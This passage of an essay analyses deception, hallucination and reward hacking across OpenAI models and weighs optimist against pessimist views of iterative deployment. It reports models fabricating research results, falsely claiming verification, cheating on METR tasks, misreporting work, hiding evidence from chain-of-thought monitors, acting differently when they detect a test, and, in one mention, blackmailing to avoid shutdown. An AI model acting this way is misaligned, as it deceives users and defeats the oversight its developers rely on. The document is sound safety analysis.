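OpenAI's record on deception is much less steady. Its chain-of-thought monitor flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1's everyday responses as deceptive, more than three times GPT-5's rate and higher than o3's 4.8%. A month later, GPT-5.2's rate was 1.6%. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures come from a trial on real users before release, and the mix of conversations may have differed from the mix behind the August figures for GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI still compares the two sets, describing GPT-5.2's rate as slightly lower than GPT-5's.

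GPT-5.1 also had a fault OpenAI had not seen before, which it calls calculator hacking. The model used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI began to count this separately with GPT-5.4 and found no cases in its simulated ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In December, OpenAI also repeated the three kinds of test that matched GPT-5's honesty training. The August card gave only one figure for missing images, so that figure appears in two rows here.

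| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing images, strict answer format | 87% | 9% | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient answer format | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54% |

The improvement lasted for broken browsing tools but was largely lost for missing images, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on exactly that problem. When a question required an answer in a fixed format, GPT-5.2 described a missing chart as readily as o3 did.

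OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them over saying that it couldn't answer. Such an instruction does leave no room to say that there is no image. But GPT-5.1 made up an answer to only a third of the same prompts, and GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient, so strict instructions can't be the whole explanation.

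The rise in coding deception is less worrying. In some tasks, the instructions didn't match the code GPT-5.2 had been given, and it tried to write the entire missing program. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model made an honest attempt instead of falsely claiming success.

GPT-5.4 misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, though still rarely. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 on some kinds of deception and worse on others. It appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the test conversations caused false alarms.

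GPT-5.6 Sol improved in one setting and got worse in another. When OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with it, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed its uncertainty 10% less often. These changes passed a fairly weak statistical test. At OpenAI's threshold, about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed, and the company did not correct for testing several categories at once.

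In long coding jobs inside OpenAI, however, Sol more often did things a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. When someone challenged it, Sol found that the script had inserted the known answer.

METR, the non-profit that had caught o3 tampering with a timer, found so much cheating by Sol that it couldn't measure the model's abilities. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of its estimates for Sol robust.

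GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overclaiming success, in 19.5% of Sol's attempts and 13.6% of Astra's, which is still a high rate for a model that people trust to work unsupervised.

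That improvement didn't last. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, and GPT-6.2 Astra were both less candid about their work than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI links these lapses to traits that users want. It connects GPT-5.2's invented answers to stricter obedience, and GPT-5.5's near-constant share of faulty responses to a greater number of claims. It suspects that Sol's fabrications came partly from greater persistence, and says that instructions to keep going can make them worse. GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks. Obedience, detail and persistence can each lead a model to produce something when it should admit that it can't. If OpenAI is right, there is a trade-off between usefulness and candour, and making a model more useful can undo part of an earlier repair. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates any of these traits, so this remains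 a plausible reading of several separate cases.

### Why deception is becoming harder to measure

The everyday deception rates depend on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. A lower rate could therefore mean that Astra deceives less or that it leaves less evidence. The coding and broken-search tests avoid this problem because they are based on the model's final message to the user.

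A second problem is that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by looking only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

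Apollo Research was more doubtful about its own results. In a simulated research job on the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests at maximum effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

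### Guessing when the model doesn't know

The best outside test of guessing is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. It contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 economically relevant topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores nothing, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Artificial Analysis scales the total to run from −100 to 100.

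It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator. It takes the questions the model failed to get right and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Applying both formulas to OpenAI's SimpleQA scores from August 2025 shows how they can disagree:

| SimpleQA, August 2025 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate, as defined by Artificial Analysis |
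|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |

The small model has the lowest index but by far the best hallucination rate. That rate measures a model's tendency to guess, regardless of how much it knows. GPT-5's large model had hardly improved on o3's rate.

Models from other companies show the same split. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, only three models had an index above zero, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13 by answering about 53% of the questions correctly. But its hallucination rate was 88%, so it rarely declined to answer the questions it couldn't get right.

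OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. The newsletter writer karozieminski quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that the model was "more likely to answer a question when it does not ‘know’ the answer." Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, less than half of GPT-5.5's. The guessing that OpenAI observed in o3 had therefore persisted through a year of new models, while a competitor's models of similar ability guessed much less. These scores predate GPT-6, and Astra's behavior may have changed since.

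When a model knows more, guessing can hurt its score less, even if the model is no more cautious. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Even if it had answered all the remaining questions wrongly, its index would be about 42, far above that of any model at the test's launch.

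### Did the benchmarks change?

Kalai and colleagues had wanted the most prominent tests to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty to the model. The most visible step in that direction came in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking that combines several tests. Wrong guesses now lower a model's score in a general ranking as well as in a specialist one. But the effect is small, because the index also included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Kalai and colleagues had criticised both tests, which still give no credit for "I don't know".

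SimpleQA Verified fixed faulty questions in OpenAI's quiz but kept the F-score, which can reward guessing, as its main measure.

The way results are reported can also make errors harder to see. *Honesty & Hallucinations* leads with the share of right answers on AA-Omniscience, although the test was designed to penalise wrong ones. On another set of hard questions, the digest gives 60.1% right and 12.9% unsure for Mythos Preview. It doesn't state how many attempted answers were false, but the remaining 27% must be wrong, which is 31% of the answers the model attempted.

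OpenAI's newer test of factual errors has the opposite weakness. It counts how many responses contain an error, so a model that declined to answer anything would get a perfect score. A developer using it needs another measure of how much useful information the model left out. OpenAI's researchers had recommended tests that give the model a confidence target, but the hallucination sections of the cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't describe any.

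Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so since April 2026 OpenAI has subtracted points for length when scoring health answers. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for each 500 characters beyond 2,000. The penalty discourages models from adding claims just to raise their scores, a problem closely related to guessing. But OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the penalty, so they can't adjust to it as Kalai and colleagues proposed.

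Scoring has changed only modestly. Developers who want to measure guessing have a good public test, but most of the scores they advertise still rise when a model guesses.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried to make models admit false reports after making them. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at the company described an experiment in which they trained gpt-5-thinking to write a confession, when asked, after giving its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

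Another model scores the confession solely for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer. If the model cheats on a coding test, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. In ordinary training, the model has no such reason to be candid, because admitting that it cheated could only lower its score.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That would be 22% of its violations if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, or 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. The training improved honesty only modestly, because the model was already fairly willing to confess.

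A confession doesn't prevent the false answer, so someone or something has to read the confession and act on it. Confessions are also better suited to fabricated actions than to ordinary factual errors, because a model can report that it never ran a test if its chain of thought shows this, but has nothing to report if it has learned the wrong birthday for someone and shows no sign of doubt.

OpenAI's external monitoring of GPT-6 Astra relies on a separate system that reads the model's reasoning and actions, rather than on confessions. Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than before, which makes another source of evidence more valuable, and OpenAI says it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading that text. Apollo's experiment with the data labels gives some reason to be cautious about relying on what a model admits, because Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or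 withheld corrections when the testers asked about its work afterwards.

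## How strongly the episode supports either side

By late 2026, OpenAI had largely fixed the factual errors in its models' everyday answers, which optimists about learning from released models could cite as evidence. Pessimists could cite the models' false reports about their own work, which kept recurring. Only the optimists expect such lessons to carry over to far more powerful systems.

### How far one episode can move an opinion

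An observation favours a view only if that view made it more likely than the rival view did. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a new training method producing a fault that the developer caught and partly fixed had a probability of 0.8 on the optimist's view and 0.6 on the pessimist's. Someone who began with even odds would multiply them by 0.8/0.6 to get odds of 4 to 3. Although events went the way the optimist expected, the probability that the optimist is right would rise only from 50% to about 57%.

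With the same numbers, a reader who began at 20% would end at 25%, and one who began at 90% would end at 92%. If OpenAI had missed the fault or failed to reduce it, the probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.4, and a reader who began at 50% would have ended at 33%. That outcome would therefore have weakened the case for iterative deployment more than the actual outcome strengthened it.

Eight independent episodes like this would take a reader from even odds to about 91%. Successive models from one company share staff, training methods and tests, so eight episodes from them would provide much weaker evidence.

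The pessimists' own writing supports a probability of about 0.6, though that figure may look generous to them. Yudkowsky and Soares call hallucination "both a limitation and a misalignment" in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of their book's online supplement. A model trained on legal briefs learns to sound like a lawyer and cite cases. When it has no case to cite, an invented one is closer to its training text than an admission of ignorance, even if the user asked it to admit when it doesn't know.

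Yudkowsky and Soares then decline to predict whether anyone will fix this. A fix would be lucrative and many people are working on one, which could mean that it will come soon or that the problem is unusually hard. They write, "It doesn't matter much to our argument either way." On that reasoning, GPT-5's lower error rate does little to weaken their argument, and a higher rate would have done little to strengthen it.

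They also suggest that reliability might be the last thing AI systems need to cross some critical threshold. If so, OpenAI's repair made its models more capable as well as more truthful, and may have brought the first critical try closer.

The episode is much better evidence against a narrower worry from the spring of 2025, that models would become steadily less truthful as developers did more reinforcement learning. Suppose what followed had a probability of 0.2 if that worry was right and 0.8 if the optimist was right. Someone who began at even odds would then be 80% confident in the optimist's view.

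### Which details separate the two views

OpenAI released o3 without knowing why it gave more false answers than o1. This does little to distinguish the two views, because a developer who followed iterative deployment well and a reckless one would both release a model with a mild, visible fault. OpenAI later published a theory of hallucination without explaining why o3 did worse than o1. That omission is stronger evidence, but it favours the pessimists only slightly, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private whether or not they understand them.

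The fix also came before the published theory. Pessimists expect this order because they think developers suppress faults they don't understand, but some optimists expect it too. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions are very effective. To stop its agents from engaging in behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, Anthropic added training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. Leike reports that such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there.

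Leike's account is good evidence that a developer can remove a fault without a full theory of it. But a developer who knows only that some training data worked can't predict when it will stop working. OpenAI's repair was at least partly informed, since its new training tasks targeted a cause it suspected.

GPT-5's uneven results are somewhat more likely if the pessimist is right. If training had made the model honest in general, the gains should have extended further beyond the tests that resembled the training.

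The later relapse best distinguishes the two views, because Yudkowsky had described it in 2022 as one way a lesson can fail. When the prompt required a strict format, GPT-5.2 invented answers about missing images as readily as o3 had, only four months after GPT-5 had apparently learned not to. However, the gains in factual accuracy lasted, and optimists can fairly cite that as evidence for their view.

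To continue the illustration, suppose the lasting gain in accuracy had a probability of 0.7 on the optimist's view and 0.5 on the pessimist's, and the relapse in honesty had 0.3 and 0.6. (Each of these has to be a probability given the details already counted, or the same fact will count twice.) The combined ratio is:

4/3 × 7/5 × 1/2 = 14/15

A reader who started at even odds now ends at 48%, so the details have cancelled the small gain from the outline. A reader who thinks relapses are normal in engineering might give the relapse the same probability on both views, and would end at 65%. The result therefore depends more on how surprising the reader finds the relapse than on anything OpenAI measured in April 2025.

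### What the optimists make of o3

Optimists can argue that o3 came from a new kind of training, that OpenAI measured the model's main fault before release and published the result on release day, and that within four months a new model made about two-thirds fewer false claims in everyday use. The losses users reported in the meantime were mostly small.

In Leike's longer version of this story, o3 ("o3 lies a lot") is one of several early models, along with o1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 4, that had a lot of reinforcement learning and behaved worryingly. He thinks nobody could be sure beforehand that developers would manage the problem, because some theories of AI risk predict that models will become deceptive as training makes them better at pursuing goals. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the problem, which he now says "didn't age well".

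Leike changed his mind largely because of automated auditing, in which one model puts another in a difficult scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the transcript. Claude models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025, and he rates GPT-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them.

But GPT-5.2 also got worse again on missing images. A model can evidently score well on an audit for serious misconduct and still be dishonest in more ordinary ways. Leike himself calls the method very imperfect, and he works for a company with an interest in the result.

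Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then a safety researcher, went further in November 2025. His *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argued that models cheat on their tasks much less than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, and that every release seems to reduce the problem. He left his job the next month because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

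Commenters disagreed with Garriga-Alonso, and one gave an example much like o3's behaviour. The commenter had asked ChatGPT to extract quotes from a scanned document, and it invented them all, then invented more when asked for real ones. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, ChatGPT gave a short quote that was in it, but apparently from memory, since it then said it couldn't read the file. He conceded that hallucinations might be a kind of "misaligned lies" that will be hard to remove, and called this "a bit of an update". The likelihood calculation would suggest a change of about that size.

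David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved much further towards the optimists. He was the user to whom o3 claimed to have phoned a café about oatmeal. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if there is no further progress on alignment. *Transformer* links his optimism to methods that use AI to oversee AI, and to models being more aligned than he expected. It doesn't mention o3, so his change of mind is weak evidence about this episode.

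A pessimist can reply that OpenAI fixed what its customers could see. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked whether making models more useful requires solving reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi answered that developers will work hard to fix it wherever it does visible harm, but that the known remedies "hide or postpone the problem". If so, the speed of the GPT-5 repair shows how quickly a company fixes a fault that costs it money, and the company may take far longer to fix one that doesn't.

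John Wentworth makes a more general version of this reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He thinks people can probably fix the problems they can see and iterate on, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where that process fails. He would therefore expect iteration to succeed with o3, and its success is little evidence about the cases that worry him. An optimist can answer that his argument depends on such cases existing, and that each new kind of fault fixed by iteration makes them a little less likely. That is true, but hallucination was always one of the faults that iteration was more likely to fix easily.

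### What the pessimists make of o3

Pessimists can argue from the same months that a change of method undid earlier progress. Futurism noted at the time that each new OpenAI model had hallucinated a little less than the last until o3 and o4-mini. For those two models, OpenAI changed its training, got a worse result that it could not explain, and sold them anyway.

Other abilities may have declined along with truthfulness. In *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, Gavin Leech gives results from ADeLe, a system that breaks test performance down into separate abilities. GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 showed no declines from the models before them, but 11% of abilities fell from o1 to o3. This suggests that the new training traded some abilities for others, though noise in the tests could also produce a few small declines.

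In April 2025, thezvi wrote that models need to become more precisely aligned as they improve, and that "we are seeing the opposite." He quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who blamed training: "Agents trained with reinforcement learning reward hack by default." Yudkowsky and Soares see a similar pattern in an earlier method, training models to satisfy users. They write that this could in theory have fixed hallucination, but in practice the models kept hallucinating and also began to flatter people. On this account, every new training method, including the next one, will introduce its own failure.

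The best reply is that later models made fewer factual errors even as developers kept expanding reinforcement learning. Leike makes this point about misbehaviour in general. This improvement is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models untruthful whatever else developers do. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that new methods bring unpleasant surprises, because an optimist has to concede the surprise and argue that it did little harm. The evidence of steady progress was also thinner than Leike suggests, at least for hallucination. In December 2025, Leech still found "extremely mixed evidence" on its trend.

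An optimist can defend the decision to release o3 by saying that OpenAI took a small risk with it and was more careful when the risks grew. In 2026 OpenAI gave only some of its own staff access to a model built for very long tasks. After the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened its safeguards and then restored limited access. It was still iterating, but with far fewer people exposed than with o3. A pessimist can reply that OpenAI still needed the failures to happen before it could learn from them, and can cite the company's own conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

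thezvi doesn't belong entirely to either camp. He thought o3's behaviour was a bad sign for future models, but also called it very good news, because it alerted people to problems to come. He was glad that the lies were so implausible. He also quoted Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who said he would be calmer once two things were true. Models would have to stop planning how to deceive their users "millions of times a day", and research into their inner workings would have to show that the fix had not just pushed deception below the surface.

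Neither condition clearly held by the end of 2026. Even GPT-5.2, which had one of the lowest rates of flagged deception that OpenAI reported, had 16,000 flagged responses per million. OpenAI has published rates for later models too, but falling rates alone can't meet Brundage's second condition.

### How far the lesson carries

Factual hallucination was an easy fault to repair because people can check it against the world, it does not resist correction, and someone can usually fix each error. We can see how much the optimist's argument depends on each of these properties by considering faults that lack it.

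OpenAI could count o3's wrong answers because it knew the right ones, and it could use the same kind of check to train the next model. Without a check, developers can only reward answers that look right. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is still unsolved. He writes that researchers are working "on easy mode" for now because they can read and understand what models produce. Later, he says, the work will feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent a good part of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, made little progress and doesn't really know why.

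Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in his experience, recent models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one expert's impression, but it is what one would expect if training had removed false claims mainly where a grader could catch them.

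Developers could still train models to be honest on tasks they can check and hope the honesty carries over to tasks they can't. GPT-5's honesty training carried over only weakly to AbstentionBench, which is a reason not to rely on this.

A problem that resists correction would do more damage to the case for iterative deployment. A factual error such as a wrong birthday is wrong whether or not the model is being tested, so a lower error rate means fewer errors, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could get a lower rate without improving. thezvi warned in 2025 that penalising the cheating developers can identify trains a model to cheat in ways they can't, which would leave them thinking they had solved a problem that was still growing.

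The evidence on this so far is mixed. Leech reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9% in scenarios designed to tempt it. Leike reports a more encouraging result for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed training data that had caused much of the model's awareness of tests, and the final model was both less aware and better behaved. Leike's best guess is that awareness explains only a small part of the progress, but he doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

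Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also thinks things have gone fairly well. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though too slowly for the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. He considers the lack of significant scheming perhaps the most important good news so far, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. But he warns that if models began scheming, it would be hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

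Between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI measured a fault, trained against it and measured again. If a model did resist correction, that cycle would no longer be enough, and developers would need evidence that the model couldn't easily shape, such as records of its actions or studies of its internal activity.

The optimist's argument also relies on people being able to correct errors. In *ASI will likely be misaligned* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Alek Westover restates Yudkowsky's objection in programmers' terms: new code always has bugs, and nobody can iterate on a bug that has killed everyone. The optimist's argument then rests only on what developers learned from failures people survived.

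Garriga-Alonso doubts that such an all-or-nothing moment will come. As Transformer quotes him, new models need too much capital and improve too slowly during training for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage, so "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they then have many more options, including hiding what they do. o3 was far from that point, so its hallucinations can't help decide between the two views.

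Many failures are worse than a wrong birthday but short of a catastrophe. An agent that deletes a company's files does damage that the next model can't undo, but the developer can still learn from it. Iteration still works in such cases, but each lesson comes with more harm, which strengthens the case for small, closely watched releases over releases like o3's.

### Fabricated actions as an intermediate case

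The false reports that o3 gave about its own actions have each convenient property only in part.

| | Wrong fact | Fabricated action | Hidden aim in a very powerful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check it? | Yes, against outside sources | Only with a record of what the model did | Perhaps not |
| Does it resist correction? | No | o3 defended it when challenged | Yes, by assumption |
| Can people put it right? | Usually | Often, if they notice in time | No |
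| What happened after GPT-5? | Errors stayed down | Rates rose and fell | Unknown |

When a user challenged o3 about its prime number, it backed up one made-up test with a second. This resistance was mild because it hindered the user but not OpenAI, which could read the model's chain of thought and train its successor differently.

Whether such behaviour is lying matters for what comes next. In the dispute over the scanned document, one of Garriga-Alonso's commenters argued that hallucination was enough to explain the invented quotes. An invented weather report still looks like a weather report, the commenter said, so an invented quote will look like what the user wanted. The commenter who had raised the case replied that the model very likely "knew" it couldn't read the document and hid this from the user. The invented quotes were also exactly what would have earned a high reward if they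 had been real.

A third commenter said that errors from unreliability should fade as models become more capable, while deliberate deception will probably get worse. Only errors from unreliability fit comfortably with the optimist's hopes. Halstead and Westover note that when a model writes no chain of thought, it can be unclear whether an error comes from hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception.

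The commenters also argued about the remedy. The commenter with the document expected developers to "hide a general tendency by patching an individual kind of instance". Another, who had offered to pass the case on as internal feedback, agreed that patches would not make models completely honest and described that goal as a longer-term effort. The next month, GPT-5.2 regressed on missing images, which looks very much like a case where training had corrected some instances and left the tendency in place.

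The fixes lasted better for wrong facts than for fabricated actions, as a pessimist would predict. But two kinds of fault are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI changed its tests for both in the meantime. The relapses might also have come from some other change in training, unrelated to how easy each fault was to check.

### The failures nobody noticed

Arguments from o3, on either side, rely on a fault that someone noticed. OpenAI found the rise in false answers with its own test, and public use exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy. The record would not include a fault that no test detected and no one complained about.

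The public record can make a model look more reliable than it is, because it includes only the faults the developer found. If a model has ten serious faults and its developer finds six and fixes five, the record shows that 83% were fixed, though half of the original ten remain. If the next model also has ten faults but they are harder to see, the developer might find only four and fix them all. The record would then improve to 100%, while the number of remaining faults would rise from five to six.

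The same problem lowers the 57% in the earlier illustration. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 covered both catching the fault and partly fixing it. Suppose the chance of catching it was 0.9 on the optimist's view and 0.7 on the pessimist's. People discuss o3 because someone caught its fault, so the fact that it was caught can't count as evidence. Once the developer has caught the fault, the chance of a partial fix is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, on the optimist's view and 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, on the pessimist's. Starting from even odds, the probability of the optimist's view then rises only to 51%.

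Similar selection can happen in training. An essay on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, describes developers who repeatedly correct systems that drift out of alignment. They correct only the ones they catch, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time. Better detectors slow this down but don't stop it. To stop it, developers would have to prevent the drift or improve their detection faster than misaligned systems evade it.

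OpenAI uses the example of a stock trader who breaks the law and is very good at hiding it. From the outside, he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more effective, so a firm that promoted people based on their results and clean records would end up promoting him.

None of this describes o3, which made its false claims openly, and users caught many of them within hours. But it does affect how to interpret the fix, because training that removed mostly the absurd claims, such as the phone calls to a café, would make complaints fall faster than deception. The monitor that reads a model's chain of thought partly guards against this, because it doesn't depend on users noticing the deception.

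OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results, including o3's. Leech thinks it is lucky that misalignment showed up early, since scheming might have appeared only once models were capable of catastrophe. He suspects that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 misbehave less often than o3 but are riskier when they do. He also suspects that people are less sure of all this than they were before.

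Selection can also make the models look worse than they are. People seldom post a model's ordinary correct answers, and Garriga-Alonso points out that those who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. This bias matters more for anecdotes than for measured rates, which count the correct answers too. The main defence against faults that nobody has thought to measure is to search for them without a particular test in mind, as OpenAI did when it looked through real conversations for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Such a search still depends on the model or the user leaving some sign that something went wrong.
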